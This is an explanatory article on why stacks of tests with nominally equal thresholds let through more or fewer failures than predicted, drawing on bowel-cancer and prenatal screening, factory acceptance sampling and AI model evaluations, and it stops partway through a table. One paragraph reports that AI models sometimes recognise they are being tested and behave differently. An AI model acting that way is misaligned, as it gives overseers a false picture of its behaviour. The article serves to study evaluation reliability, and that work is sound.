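# Layered pre-deployment tests with nominally equal thresholds: why predicted and observed failure rates differ

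## What a stack of tests predicts, and how equal thresholds can differ

Factories, hospitals and AI companies seldom rely on a single test before they ship a product, clear a patient or release a model. They run two or more, often with what looks like the same standard for each, such as the same maximum share of defects, the same risk cut-off or the same description of an unacceptable answer. A *stack of tests* is such a series together with a rule for combining the results. A statistician can use the error rates of the separate tests to calculate how many bad items should get through the whole stack. This predicted rate often differs from the rate observed once the items are in use, and the same few causes turn up in very different fields.

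A stool test for bowel cancer gives a small example. The faecal immunochemical test measures traces of blood, and a result above 10 micrograms of haemoglobin per gram counts as positive. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, used Oxford records of 1,309 patients who took the test twice with the same cut-off, and compared the results with hospital diagnoses. The first test detected 9 of the 10 patients who had cancer. If the repeat test had the same chance of detecting cancer regardless of the first result, it would find 90% of the cancers the first test missed, and the two tests together would detect 99.0%. They actually detected 90.0%, because the repeat test missed the same patient.

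Ten cancers are far too few to establish the true figure (the 95% confidence interval runs from 59.6% to 98.2%). The 1,299 patients without cancer provide better evidence. The calculation predicted that 81.1% of them would test negative twice, but 86.4% did, so 177 people had a false alarm instead of the predicted 245 or so. The repeated test therefore found fewer cancers and raised fewer false alarms than predicted, as one would expect if a patient's second result tends to resemble the first.

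### Terms

A *threshold*, or cut-off, is the value of a test result at which the decision changes from pass to fail. A *false pass* is a bad item that a test lets through, and a *false alarm* is a good item that a test flags. In medicine, *sensitivity* is the share of bad items that a test flags, and *specificity* is the share of good items that it passes. The *base rate* is the share of bad items, or of affected people, before any test. In the Oxford data it was 10 in 1,309, a little under 1%.

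*Nominally equal thresholds* have the same wording or the same number, whatever they do in practice. What they do in practice is their *effective strictness*: how likely a test is to fail an item with a given true failure rate. (Factory inspectors plot the reverse, the chance of passing at each true failure rate, as an *operating characteristic curve*.)

The same numerical threshold can be much stricter in one test than in another. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes two formulas, QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham, that estimate a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. Doctors have traditionally treated a risk of 20% as high. Of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, that cut-off selects 110 for treatment with QRISK2-2011 and 206 with NICE Framingham. The two formulas are almost equally good at ranking patients by risk, but NICE Framingham overestimates the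 risk. A man with a Framingham score of 20% therefore has an actual risk below 20%, and more men reach the cut-off.

In tests of AI systems, the *grader*, or judge, is the person or model that decides whether a system's response counts as a failure. The *harness* is the software, prompts and tools through which the system takes the test. A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability, for instance in helping someone make a biological weapon, at which an AI company promises stronger safeguards. One laboratory's test can be stricter than another's because the grader or harness differs, even if both use the same questions and pass mark.

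### Two rules for combining results

Most release decisions follow the rule that an item goes out only if it passes every test. Medical statisticians call this the OR rule, or "Any+", because a flag from any one test blocks the item. A bad item gets through only if every test misses it. If the tests make their errors independently, their miss rates multiply, so two tests that each miss 10% of bad items jointly miss 1%. False alarms accumulate, however, because a good item also has to pass every test. If each test flags 5% of good items, again independently, two tests flag 9.75% of them and ten flag about 40%. Anyone who runs ten such tests must expect many false alarms and needs a procedure for dismissing them.

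The contrasting rule flags an item only if every test flags it (the AND rule, or "Both+"). *Time for a diagnostic sea-change* points out that public health programmes often test this way, most notably for HIV. A highly sensitive test comes first, and a highly specific one then confirms the positives. Under this rule the tests' false-alarm rates multiply, which makes false alarms rarer, but misses accumulate because a bad item escapes if either test misses it. With the same two tests, only 0.25% of good items are flagged, but 19% of bad items escape. The same tests at the same thresholds can therefore miss 1% or 19% of bad items, depending on how the results are combined. From here on, the rule is that an item must pass every test.

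### The prediction, in three steps

Suppose 10% of 100,000 items are bad, and each item must pass two tests before release. Test A and Test B each pass 10% of bad items and 95% of good ones. Of the 10,000 bad items, 1,000 pass Test A and 100 of those pass Test B. Of the 90,000 good items, 85,500 pass Test A and 81,225 of those pass Test B.

A customer cares less about the share of bad items that escaped than about the share of escaped items among the ones on sale. Bayes' rule turns the one into the other. Write b for the base rate, m for the share of bad items that each test misses, and g for the share of good items that each test passes:

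share of bad items among those released = (b × m_A × m_B) / (b × m_A × m_B + (1 − b) × g_A × g_B)

With the numbers above, the share of released items that are bad is 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.81225), or 0.12%. This share depends on the base rate as much as on the tests. With the same two tests, it would be 0.47% if 30% of the arriving items were bad, and 0.011% if 1% were.

Now suppose Test B's threshold has the same wording as Test A's, but Test B misses 30% of bad items. Then 300 bad items get through, and the share rises to 0.37%.

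The third step leaves Test B's overall miss rate at 10% and changes only which items it misses. Test B now misses 600 of the 1,000 bad items that Test A missed (60%) and 400 of the 9,000 that Test A caught. Anyone who checked Test B alone on known bad items would confirm the advertised 10%. Yet 0.73% of the items in the released batch are now bad, six times the prediction.

| What happens | Bad items released | Good items released | Share bad |
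|---|---|---|---|
| Test A alone | 1,000 | 85,500 | 1.16% |
| Both tests, as specified, with independent errors | 100 | 81,225 | 0.12% |
| Test B misses 30% of bad items | 300 | 81,225 | 0.37% |
| Test B misses 60% of what Test A missed | 600 | 81,225 | 0.73% |
| Test B misses everything that Test A missed | 1,000 | 81,225 | 1.22% |

The last row is the extreme case, and it is slightly worse than using Test A alone because Test B removes only good items from the batch. All the rows with a 10% miss rate for each test are consistent with the same two specification sheets. Without knowing how the errors overlap, the share of bad items can only be narrowed to between zero and 1.22%.

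*Shared errors* are mistakes that two tests tend to make on the same items, and they make it wrong to simply multiply the tests' error rates. Multiplying requires that one test's result give no information about the other's among the bad items alone, and again among the good items alone. Any two decent tests will still agree much of the time across all items, since both respond to whether an item is bad. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that if the tests also tend to agree among the bad items, the second test is more sensitive on items the first one flagged and less sensitive on items it passed. When an item must pass every test, the lower sensitivity is the relevant one, because only the items that the first test passed matter.

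Analysts still assume independence, partly for convenience. According to *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, another reason is that manufacturers typically do not report how their test's errors depend on those of another test. *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* explains that the assumption can be checked whenever a better source gives the true state of each item. The check requires results from both tests on the same items.

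An overlap of 60% is close to what researchers have measured for AI graders. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had three leading models from three companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) pick the better of two responses in 400 pairs with trusted answers. Each model was right 91 to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independence would imply. In the third step above, Test A and Test B each have a 10% miss rate, their errors also have a correlation of 0.56, and they miss together six times as often as independence would imply.

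Using a grader from a different company is the obvious remedy, but the evidence for it is mixed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from the same developer share substantially more errors than models from different developers. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference, with a correlation of 0.42 between leading judges from different providers and 0.40 between three Gemini models from Google. Different measures may partly explain the disagreement. The earlier study measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, while Hossain and colleagues' later study measures how often they are wrong on the same item.

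An experiment on pairs of AI agents fits the later result better. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran 18,000 missions in which one agent handed its work to another. When the two agents were copies of one model, both failed in 90.0% of the missions in which at least one failed. Using a different model as the second agent significantly weakened this tendency to fail together. Choosing that model from a different vendor did not weaken it further.

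Hossain and colleagues did reduce the overlap by pairing strong judges with small, openly available ones, which lowered the correlation to 0.07. But an independent test is useful only if it is also accurate, and the small judges were right only about two thirds of the time. A majority vote of the mixed group did slightly worse on those 400 pairs than the three leading models did (91.5% against 93.3%).

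### One released system, and the rule of three

The 0.12% in the worked example is the share of bad items in a released batch, about 12 in every 10,000. But a company that releases a language model releases only one item, and the rate its users experience is how often that model misbehaves. A stack of tests might be excellent at picking the best of a hundred candidate models and still reveal very little about whether the chosen model gives a harmful answer once in a thousand conversations or once in a million.

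Repeated testing shows that a single pass or fail describes such a system poorly. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), models given the same prompts repeatedly failed at an average rate of about 5.5%, even with temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is, at zero. A prompt with that failure rate passes a single run 94.5% of the time.

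If a system gets through n trials without a failure, the *rule of three* gives an upper limit of about 3/n for its true failure rate, with 95% confidence. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The limit is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule, for n above 30, to surgeons reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. A surgeon with 300 such operations can rule out a complication rate above about 1%, but not a lower one.

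By the same arithmetic, a thousand clean test conversations are compatible with a failure rate of 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 failures in a million conversations. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a model may behave well throughout a small trial and then reveal dangerous information when it receives billions of requests. To forecast such failures, they estimate the probability that each test query produces the unwanted behaviour, then extrapolate from the largest of those probabilities. They report successful forecasts for up to a thousand times more queries than they tested.

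The rule of three also assumes that the n trials resemble actual use, which is rarely true of AI tests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, OpenAI, 2026) gives three reasons why the usual pre-release tests differ from actual use. They cover too few kinds of use, test designers select prompts for difficulty or severity, and models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. The failure rate on hard prompts may therefore be much higher than the rate among ordinary users, and a model that passes a narrow set of prompts may still fail in uses the test didn't cover.

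The limit is also not an estimate. In drug safety, where guidance recommends the rule for side effects that never appeared in trials, *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that it can assign some of them a higher frequency than they really have. Suppose Test A and Test B each caught all of 300 known bad items. The rule then gives each test a miss rate of at most 1%, and multiplying these limits gives 0.01% for the stack. That product is too cautious because combining such limits makes the result more pessimistic than the stated 5% implies, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* notes. It is also too optimistic because it assumes that the tests err independently. Which effect is larger depends on how much the tests' misses overlap, which the 300 clean results don't show.

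### Calibration

*Calibration* is agreement between predicted rates and the rates later observed. Its simplest form, mean calibration, compares the average predicted risk with the overall rate of events. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* expresses it as a ratio of observed to expected events. A factory that predicted 0.12% bad items and found 0.73% would have a ratio of about six. For a released AI model, Williams and colleagues call this comparison "rate calibration", meaning how close the forecast frequency of each kind of misbehaviour came to its frequency in real use.

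Predictions can be right on average even when they are too high for some cases and too low for others. A stricter form of calibration therefore requires that, among patients with an estimated risk of 10%, about 10 in 100 have or develop the disease, and likewise at every other level of risk. Similarly, a forecast of an AI model's overall failure rate could look accurate because an overestimate for one kind of failure cancels an underestimate for another.

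Van Calster and colleagues trace poor calibration to differences between settings and to problems with the prediction method. Disease is more common in some hospitals than in others, and patient populations change over the years. The method can cause poor calibration when, for example, a model is too complex for its data or people in different places take a measurement differently. The usual correction is to update the model with outcomes from the new setting, at first by shifting all its predictions up or down and, with enough data, by re-estimating the whole model. One of their examples is a formula for blocked coronary arteries, which researchers built on 5,677 patients, 31% of whom had the disease. The formula predicted too much disease among 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, although 44% of them had it and one might therefore expect the formula to predict too little. Its predictions were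 also too extreme. Knowing how the base rate has changed is evidently not enough to tell whether predictions will be too high or too low.

The observed rate can also be inaccurate. In the Oxford study, the hospital records may have missed some cancers. When Fanshawe and colleagues allowed for that, their estimate of the sensitivity of a single stool test fell from 90.0% to 81.7%, though the size of the adjustment depends on their assumptions about the records. Small samples are a more common problem. Suppose the true share of bad items in the worked example is 0.73% and an inspector examines 100 released items. There is a 48% chance that all 100 are good. That result would be consistent with the prediction of 0.12%, but by the rule of three it excludes only rates above 3%.

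### How a prediction goes wrong

Six causes recur in the cases. Tests with nominally equal thresholds may differ in strictness, as Test B did when it missed 30%. The people who run a later test may ignore the earlier result and use the original base rate, which in the worked example means assuming that 10% of the items reaching Test B are bad when only 1.16% are. Tests may share errors. They may define failure differently, so one grader may pass a response that another would fail. Conditions of use may change, or may never have matched the test. For one kind of misbehaviour, OpenAI's simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but real use produced 35.2. The researchers attribute the gap mainly to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Finally, someone may retest an item until it passes. A bad item with a 10% chance of passing each independent attempt has a 27% chance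 of passing at least once in three attempts.

Factory inspection, prenatal screening and HIV diagnosis come first because people in those fields counted the outcomes and could compare them with the prediction. For most AI releases, nobody outside the company has counted the failures that followed, and sometimes nobody inside it has either.

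## Factory sampling inspection: one quality limit, unequal strictness

A factory that buys bolts by the thousand rarely examines every one. Inspection takes time, and some tests, such as pulling a bolt until it breaks, destroy the item. In *acceptance sampling*, an inspector instead examines a random sample from each delivery, or *lot*, and accepts or rejects the whole lot based on the result. A *sampling plan* consists of a sample size and an *acceptance number*, which is the largest number of defective items the sample may contain for the lot to pass. With a sample of 80 and an acceptance number of 2, the inspector rejects the lot if the sample contains three or more defective bolts.

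The best-known plans come from the American military. They began as Army tables in the early 1940s, according to *Choosing a Sampling Plan*, a handbook page from NIST, the US standards institute. In 1950 these merged with Navy tables and research from Columbia University to form the standard MIL-STD-105A. A civilian American version (ANSI Z1.4) followed in 1971 and an international one (ISO 2859) in 1974, with essentially the same tables. The Army stopped supporting the military standard in 1995, but the civilian versions remain current, and ISO published a new edition in 2026.

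All of them index their plans by the *acceptable quality level*, or AQL. The last military edition, the Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), defines it as the limit of a satisfactory process average, where the process average is the average share of defective items in what a supplier submits for the first time. An AQL of 1.0% therefore applies to the average over a long series of lots and does not guarantee the quality of any single lot. ISO now uses the same initials for "acceptance quality limit". The Department of Standards Malaysia's *Sampling Procedures for Inspection by Variables* (2007), a reprint of a related ISO standard, explains that the new term describes the number's function more accurately.

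### Four tests with the same limit

The buyer and supplier agree on an acceptable quality limit (AQL), and the lot size then largely determines the sampling plan. At an AQL of 1.0%, the tables for normal inspection, the default, require a sample of 13 with no defects allowed for lots of 51 to 90 items. The sample rises to 50 with one defect allowed for lots of 151 to 280, to 80 with two allowed for lots of 501 to 1,200, and to 500 with ten allowed for lots of 35,001 to 150,000.

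The binomial formula gives the chance that a lot passes. If the supplier's process makes a share p of defective items, the sample size is n and the acceptance number is c, then

chance of passing = Σ (from k = 0 to c) of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, and each term is the chance of finding exactly k defective items. The 13-item plan has only the k = 0 term, so a process with 1% defective items passes with probability 0.99^13, or 0.88. For the 80-item plan at 5% defective, the chances of finding none, one and two are 0.017, 0.070 and 0.145, so the process passes with probability 0.23.

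| Sample size and defects allowed | Passes if 1% defective | Passes if 2% defective | Passes if 5% defective | Defect rate at which one lot in ten passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13, none | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 16% |
| 50, one | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.28 | 7.6% |
| 80, two | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 | 6.5% |
| 500, ten | 0.99 | 0.58 | under 0.001 | 3.1% |

Operating characteristic curves plot these probabilities against the defect rate. They all start at 1, because a lot without defects always passes, and fall as the defect rate rises. The curve for 13 items falls gradually, while the curve for 500 items stays high up to a defect rate of about 1% and then drops steeply. An ideal curve would drop straight from 1 to 0 at the AQL, but the textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* explains that this requires inspecting every item.

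The curves also cross, so the plans have no single order of strictness. Of the four, the plan that allows no defects is the hardest on a supplier who meets the limit, since it rejects 12% of lots that are 1% defective, but it also passes half of all lots that are 5% defective. The 500-item plan, which allows ten defective items, rejects about 1% of lots at 1% defective and almost all lots at 5%.

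The Department of Defense's 1989 text acknowledges that the chance of passing at the AQL is generally higher for large samples than for small ones, and refers readers to the curves for the risks. A buyer who knows only that two parts passed "at an AQL of 1.0%" cannot tell whether bad lots of either part had a 51% chance of getting through or practically none.

These predictions assume that the inspector recognises every defect. If an inspector misses one defective item in five, a lot that is 5% defective appears to be 4% defective. Its chance of passing the 80-item plan rises from 0.23 to 0.37, even though the sample size and acceptance number are unchanged.

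The formula also assumes that defects occur independently at a constant rate, as BSI's *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes* states for a related family of plans. If a supplier's lots alternate between perfect and 10% defective, the average is 5%, for which the formula predicts that 23% of lots will pass the 80-item plan. In fact about 51% pass, because all the perfect lots pass and so do about 1% of the others. In this case the buyer benefits, since 99% of the accepted lots are perfect. Under the standard, suppliers should therefore make up each lot, as far as practicable, from items made under the same conditions at about the same time.

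### Testing a rejected lot again

A supplier whose lot fails may be tempted to resubmit it unchanged. Under the 80-item plan, a lot with 5% defective items has a 0.23 chance of passing. With a second, independent sample, the chance of passing at least once rises to 1 − (1 − 0.23)², or about 0.41. Three attempts raise it to 0.54 and five to 0.73. Under the 13-item plan, two attempts give a 0.76 chance. Resubmission therefore makes passing at an AQL of 1.0% a much weaker test, even though the inspector applies the same plan correctly each time.

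An earlier edition, the Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1963), let a supplier resubmit a rejected lot only after re-examining every item and removing or repairing the defective ones. The second inspection therefore tests a changed lot. If a lot of 1,000 bolts contains 50 defective ones and the supplier removes 40 of them, the remaining lot is about 1% defective, and its 95% chance of passing is appropriate.

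Both editions also exclude resubmitted lots from the record that determines how strictly the inspector inspects the supplier's next lots. Otherwise, a supplier could cover up a poor first result with a good second one.

However, sorting can change what the next test's result means. The ISO standard that the Department of Standards Malaysia reprinted covers inspection by measurement, in which the inspector estimates the share of defective items from the average and spread of, say, bolt diameters. It warns against using its procedures on lots already screened for defective items. This is probably because screening removes the extreme diameters, so the remaining ones no longer follow the bell-shaped distribution on which the estimate relies.

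### Second samples planned in advance

Taking a second sample is legitimate if the plan allows for it from the start. In *double sampling*, the inspector takes a second sample only if the first doesn't clearly pass or fail the lot. At an AQL of 1.0%, a lot of 151 to 280 items can have a first sample of 32. The lot passes if none is defective and fails if two or more are. If exactly one is defective, the inspector takes another 32, and the lot passes only if none of those is defective.

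Double sampling avoids the problem with repeat testing because it counts the defective items from both samples together. A lot with 5% defective items passes this plan with probability 0.26, close to the 0.28 for the single sample of 50. If the inspector ignored the defective item in the first sample and allowed one in the second, the probability would rise to 0.36.

Double sampling is meant to save work. *Attribute Sampling Plans* compares a single and a double plan for lots of 1,000. Under the single plan, inspectors test 134 items and accept the lot if they find at most three defects. Under the double plan, they test 88 items, accept the lot if they find at most one defect, and reject it if they find four or more. If they find two or three, they test another 88 and accept the lot if the total is at most four. Both plans accept 7.8% of lots that are 5% defective. For lots that are 1% defective,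 the double plan accepts slightly more (98.1% against 96.6%) and requires about 106 items on average. Double sampling is less practical when results are slow, as with microbiological tests of food that take two or three days.

Abraham Wald, a statistician in Columbia's wartime research group, extended the idea by letting the inspector decide after each item whether to accept the lot, reject it or keep inspecting. In this *sequential probability ratio test*, the buyer first chooses a good defect rate, a bad one, and how often each kind of error may occur. Accendo Reliability, a website for reliability engineers, uses 1% as the good rate and 5% as the bad one, with a 5% chance of rejecting a good lot and a 10% chance of accepting a bad one.

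The inspector then keeps a running ratio of how probable the results so far would be at 5% defective to how probable they would be at 1%. The ratio starts at 1. A defective item multiplies it by 0.05/0.01 = 5, and a good item multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. Two boundaries decide the outcome:

- reject the lot once the ratio reaches (1 − 0.10)/0.05 = 18
- accept it once the ratio falls to 0.10/(1 − 0.05) = 0.105

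If no items are defective, the ratio crosses the lower boundary after 55 items and the lot passes. One defective item delays acceptance to the 95th item, and each additional one delays it by about 40 more. Two defective items among the first nine push the ratio past the upper boundary of 18, and the lot fails immediately.

The boundaries are two parallel lines on a chart of defective items against items inspected. After k items, the inspector accepts the lot if the number of defective items is at most 0.025k − 1.36 and rejects it if the number is at least 0.025k + 1.75.

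Wald's approximations give an average sample of about 81 items for a lot with 1% defective and 58 for a lot with 5% defective, compared with 134 for the single plan. Lots in between take longer, with an average of about 98 items at 2.5% defective. The error rates stay close to the chosen 5% and 10% even though the inspector checks the evidence after every item, because Wald's boundaries account for the repeated checks. An inspector who instead keeps applying the 80-item plan until a lot passes will eventually accept almost any lot.

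### Switching rules

The plans described so far treat every lot alike, whatever happened to the previous ones. The standards add rules that make inspection stricter or more lenient as results come in. Inspection starts at the normal level. Under the Department of Defense's 1989 rules, it then changes as follows:

- Normal inspection becomes *tightened* when two lots out of five or fewer in a row fail.
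- Tightened inspection returns to normal after five lots in a row pass.
- Normal inspection can become *reduced* after ten lots in a row pass with few enough defective items in total, provided that production is steady and the people in charge want the change.
- Reduced inspection returns to normal when a lot fails or production becomes irregular.
- Sampling under the standard stops altogether once five lots have failed during a period of tightened inspection, and resumes, at the tightened level, only after the supplier has corrected the problem.

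The acceptance quality limit (AQL) is the same under normal, tightened and reduced inspection, and only the sampling plan changes. For lots of 1,201 to 3,200 items at an AQL of 1.5%, normal and tightened inspection both use a sample of 125 items, but normal inspection allows five defective items and tightened inspection allows three. Reduced inspection uses a sample of 50, accepts a lot with up to two defective items and rejects one with five or more. If there are three or four, the American standard accepts the lot but restores normal inspection for the next one. ISO removed this gap between the acceptance and rejection numbers.

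For lots of 151 to 280 items at an AQL of 1.0%, tightened inspection samples 80 items instead of 50 and still allows only one defect. If P_N is the chance that a lot passes normal inspection, the average number of lots before tightening is (2 − P_N⁴)/((1 − P_N)(1 − P_N⁴)), a formula that *Attribute Sampling Plans* takes from 1967 work by Stephens and Larson. If P_T is the chance that a lot passes tightened inspection, the chance of five failures before five consecutive passes is (1 − P_T⁵)⁵.

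| Share of items defective | Passes normal | Passes tightened | Average number of lots before tightening | Chance that tightened inspection ends in a stoppage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.97 | 0.94 | 419 | 0.1% |
| 1% | 0.91 | 0.81 | 47 | 12% |
| 2% | 0.74 | 0.52 | 9 | 82% |
| 5% | 0.28 | 0.09 | 3 | over 99.9% |

The calculation leaves out reduced inspection. A single sample of 50 barely distinguishes a supplier with 1% defective items from one with 2%, since their lots pass 91% and 74% of the time. Results accumulated over many lots distinguish them far better. A supplier with 5% defective items reaches tightened inspection after about three lots and a stoppage after five or six more. On average, only slightly more than one of its lots is accepted before the stoppage.

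A supplier exactly at the "acceptable" limit still faces tightened inspection after 47 lots on average, and one in eight periods of tightened inspection ends in a stoppage. A sensible supplier therefore keeps its defect rate well below 1%.

The stopping rule was different in the Department of Defense's 1963 edition, which required inspection to stop after ten lots in a row on the tightened level. For the plan in the table, that rule would stop a supplier at exactly 1% in 32% of tightened periods, compared with 12% under the 1989 rule. It would also let a supplier at 5% submit ten lots before the stoppage instead of five or six. The newer rule is therefore better for both the adequate supplier and the buyer, at least with this plan.

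All these rules depend on what inspectors find in samples, not on what customers find in use. A crack that the inspector's gauge can't detect will pass both normal and tightened inspection, however large the sample. The standards contain predicted pass rates and a way of recording the supplier's process average, but no count of defective items in use. The record for factory inspection therefore includes the layers, the shared limit, the prediction and the revision, but not the final outcome.

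### Whose risk the AQL controls

The plans are indexed by the AQL, even though it leaves much unspecified, because it was meant as a message to the supplier. The Department of Defense explained in 1963 that a buyer who names an AQL is telling the supplier that most lots will pass as long as the process average is no worse than that. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026) describes the purpose as using the "economic and psychological pressure of lot non-acceptance" to encourage the producer to maintain that average. Returned lots cost money, so a supplier has reason to improve the process. A small buyer can exert this pressure even if it cannot dictate how the supplier runs its factory.

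The objection is that the quality limit doesn't show the buyer's risk. Buyers care most about how bad a lot can be and still pass, and the defect rate at which one lot in ten passes ranges from 3.1% to 16% across the four plans in the first table. Statisticians call this rate the *lot tolerance percent defective*, and they could equally well index the tables by it. The 80-item plan is a "1.0% plan" when indexed by the quality limit and a "6.5% plan" when indexed by the lot tolerance. *Some Fundamental Concepts in Acceptance Sampling*, a textbook chapter, acknowledges that the different conventions have legitimate reasons but also that they have confused users.

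Defenders reply that critics are judging one plan in isolation, when the standard prescribes a scheme of plans with rules for switching between them. The 1963 and 1989 editions both make their account of the AQL conditional on users following the prescribed steps, and *Attribute Sampling Plans* warns that the benefits disappear if they don't. The last table supports this reply for a long series of lots.

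However, the chapter overstates the improvement. It says the scheme for lots of 151 to 280 items passes only one lot in ten at a defect rate of 2.85%. That can't be right, because tightened inspection alone passes 33% of lots at that rate and normal inspection passes more. By the chapter's own formula, the scheme passes one lot in ten at a defect rate of about 4.8%, which is still an improvement on the 7.6% for normal inspection alone.

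The reply fails for a buyer who purchases a single lot, since there is no earlier lot to trigger a switch and no later one to inspect more strictly. The Department of Defense's 1989 edition tells such buyers to choose a plan by the worst quality they are willing to risk accepting. It also advises against writing AQLs into military specifications as requirements. MIL-STD-1916, the military standard that followed in 1996, abandoned AQLs, and its pass-or-fail plans allow no defects in the sample.

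As the 13-item plan showed, an acceptance number of zero protects the buyer only if the sample is large enough. A buyer who wants no more than a 10% chance of accepting a large lot that is 5% defective needs a sample of 45 with no defects allowed. This plan also rejects 36% of lots that are only 1% defective. The 134-item plan with three defects allowed protects slightly better against the 5% defective lot and rejects only about 3% of the 1% defective lots, but it requires inspecting about three times as many items.

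## Prenatal screening: the same risk cut-off applied twice

Down syndrome, or trisomy 21, results from an extra copy of chromosome 21. Two procedures can diagnose it before birth. Chorionic villus sampling takes tissue from the placenta at 10 to 13 weeks of pregnancy, and amniocentesis takes fluid from around the fetus after 15 weeks. Both can cause pregnancy loss, so doctors use screening tests to decide which women should be offered these procedures. In the early 2000s a woman could have one screening test in the first trimester and another in the second, both with a risk cut-off of 1 in 270. The risk from the second test could be calculated without using the result of the first, whereas a factory inspector who follows the switching rules takes a supplier's earlier lots into account.

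The first-trimester "combined" test measures the fluid at the back of the fetus's neck (nuchal translucency) by ultrasound and two substances in the mother's blood, PAPP-A and free β-hCG. The second-trimester "triple" test measures three substances in her blood: alpha-fetoprotein, unconjugated estriol and hCG. The "quad" test adds a fourth, inhibin A.

### From marker levels to a risk

None of these markers separates affected from unaffected pregnancies cleanly. Cuckle (2014), in *Prenatal Screening Using Maternal Markers*, explains how laboratories use marker levels to calculate a risk. Normal levels change from week to week, so the laboratory first divides a woman's level by the median for unaffected pregnancies at the same stage. On a logarithmic scale, the results for affected and unaffected pregnancies form two overlapping bell curves. The *likelihood ratio* is the height of the affected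 curve at the woman's result divided by the height of the unaffected curve.

If the two curves are equally wide, the ratio has a simple formula. Let d be the distance between their averages and z the distance of the woman's result above the unaffected average, both in standard deviations. Then

likelihood ratio = exp(d × z − d²/2)

For nuchal translucency at 12 weeks, Cuckle gives a d of 1.87. An average measurement therefore has a ratio of 0.17, which divides the odds of Down syndrome by almost six. A measurement two standard deviations above average has a ratio of 7.3.

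The laboratory starts with the risk for the mother's age, converts it to odds, multiplies by the likelihood ratio for all the markers together and converts the result back to a risk. A result of 1 in 270 means that, on average, one in 270 women with that result has an affected pregnancy. Women with a risk of 1 in 270 or higher are "screen-positive". This cut-off is close to the risk of a 35-year-old before any test, which LeFevre and Sundermeyer (2020), in *Fetal Aneuploidy*, put at 1 in 296 at 16 weeks.

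The marker results needed to cross the same cut-off depend on a woman's age. A 40-year-old starts with a risk of 1 in 86, so she screens negative only if her marker results lower her odds by a factor of more than three. A 20-year-old starts with a risk of 1 in 1,177 and screens positive only if her results raise her odds by a factor of more than four.

The same cut-off also gives different results with different tests. In Cuckle's model, for women with an average age of 27, a cut-off of 1 in 250 on the triple test detects 64% of affected pregnancies and flags 4.7% of unaffected ones, while the same cut-off on the combined test detects 81% and flags 2.4%. A cut-off's meaning also depends on whether it refers to risk at birth or in mid-pregnancy, because some affected pregnancies miscarry in between. In sample calculations from the College of American Pathologists' *Second Trimester Serum Testing*,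 a risk of 1 in 270 at birth corresponds to about 1 in 210 in mid-pregnancy.

Another of those samples is from a woman aged 25 and a half with a very high level of inhibin A. If her doctor dates the pregnancy from her last period, her risk is 1 in 3,900 by the triple test and 1 in 300 by the quad test. If the doctor dates it by ultrasound, the same marker values give risks of 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 96. Only the quad test with ultrasound dating is positive at the 1 in 270 cut-off.

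### Starting again from age

Suppose a woman's age gives her a risk of 1 in 300, or odds of 1 to 299. Her first test divides the odds by ten, which lowers her risk to about 1 in 3,000. A few weeks later, the second test multiplies the odds by three. If the laboratory carries the first result forward, it calculates her risk as about 1 in 1,000 and she is screen-negative. If it starts again from her age, it calculates her risk as about 1 in 100 and she is screen-positive.

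The error can also go the other way, as with the second woman here:

| | First woman | Second woman |
|---|---|---|
| Risk from age | 1 in 300 | 1 in 300 |
| Effect of first test on the odds | divides by 10 | multiplies by 10 |
| Effect of second test on the odds | multiplies by 3 | divides by 3 |
| Risk using both tests | 1 in 1,000 (negative) | 1 in 90 (positive) |
| Risk using age and second test only | 1 in 100 (positive) | 1 in 900 (negative) |

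The second calculation is correct for a woman who has had no earlier test. For these two women, it ignores the more informative of their two results. A doctor who acts on any positive result will offer both women a diagnostic procedure, so the first woman gets a false alarm the laboratory could have avoided. A doctor who trusts only the latest result will also wrongly reassure the second woman.

Multiplying the two effects is itself an approximation, because the blood markers are correlated and both tests measure forms of hCG.

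### What happened when women took both tests

The best record of this practice comes from an American trial. *First-trimester screening for trisomies 21 and 18* (2003) reports the trial's first stage, in which 8,514 women had the combined test and 61 of the pregnancies were affected by Down syndrome. At a cut-off of 1 in 270, the test detected 85.2% of the affected pregnancies and flagged 9.4% of the unaffected ones.

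The women learned their results and could then choose to have a triple test in the second trimester. *Sequential Pathways of Testing After First-Trimester Screening for Trisomy 21* (Platt, Greene and colleagues, 2004) reported what happened to those who did. The triple test used a standard second-trimester risk calculation, apparently without the first result, and again a cut-off of 1 in 270.

| First result | Women | Had second test | Affected pregnancies among those retested | Detected by second test | Unaffected pregnancies flagged by second test |
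|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 7,392 | 4,145 | 7 | 6 | 8.9% |
| Positive | 813 | 180 | 7 | 7 | 38.7% |

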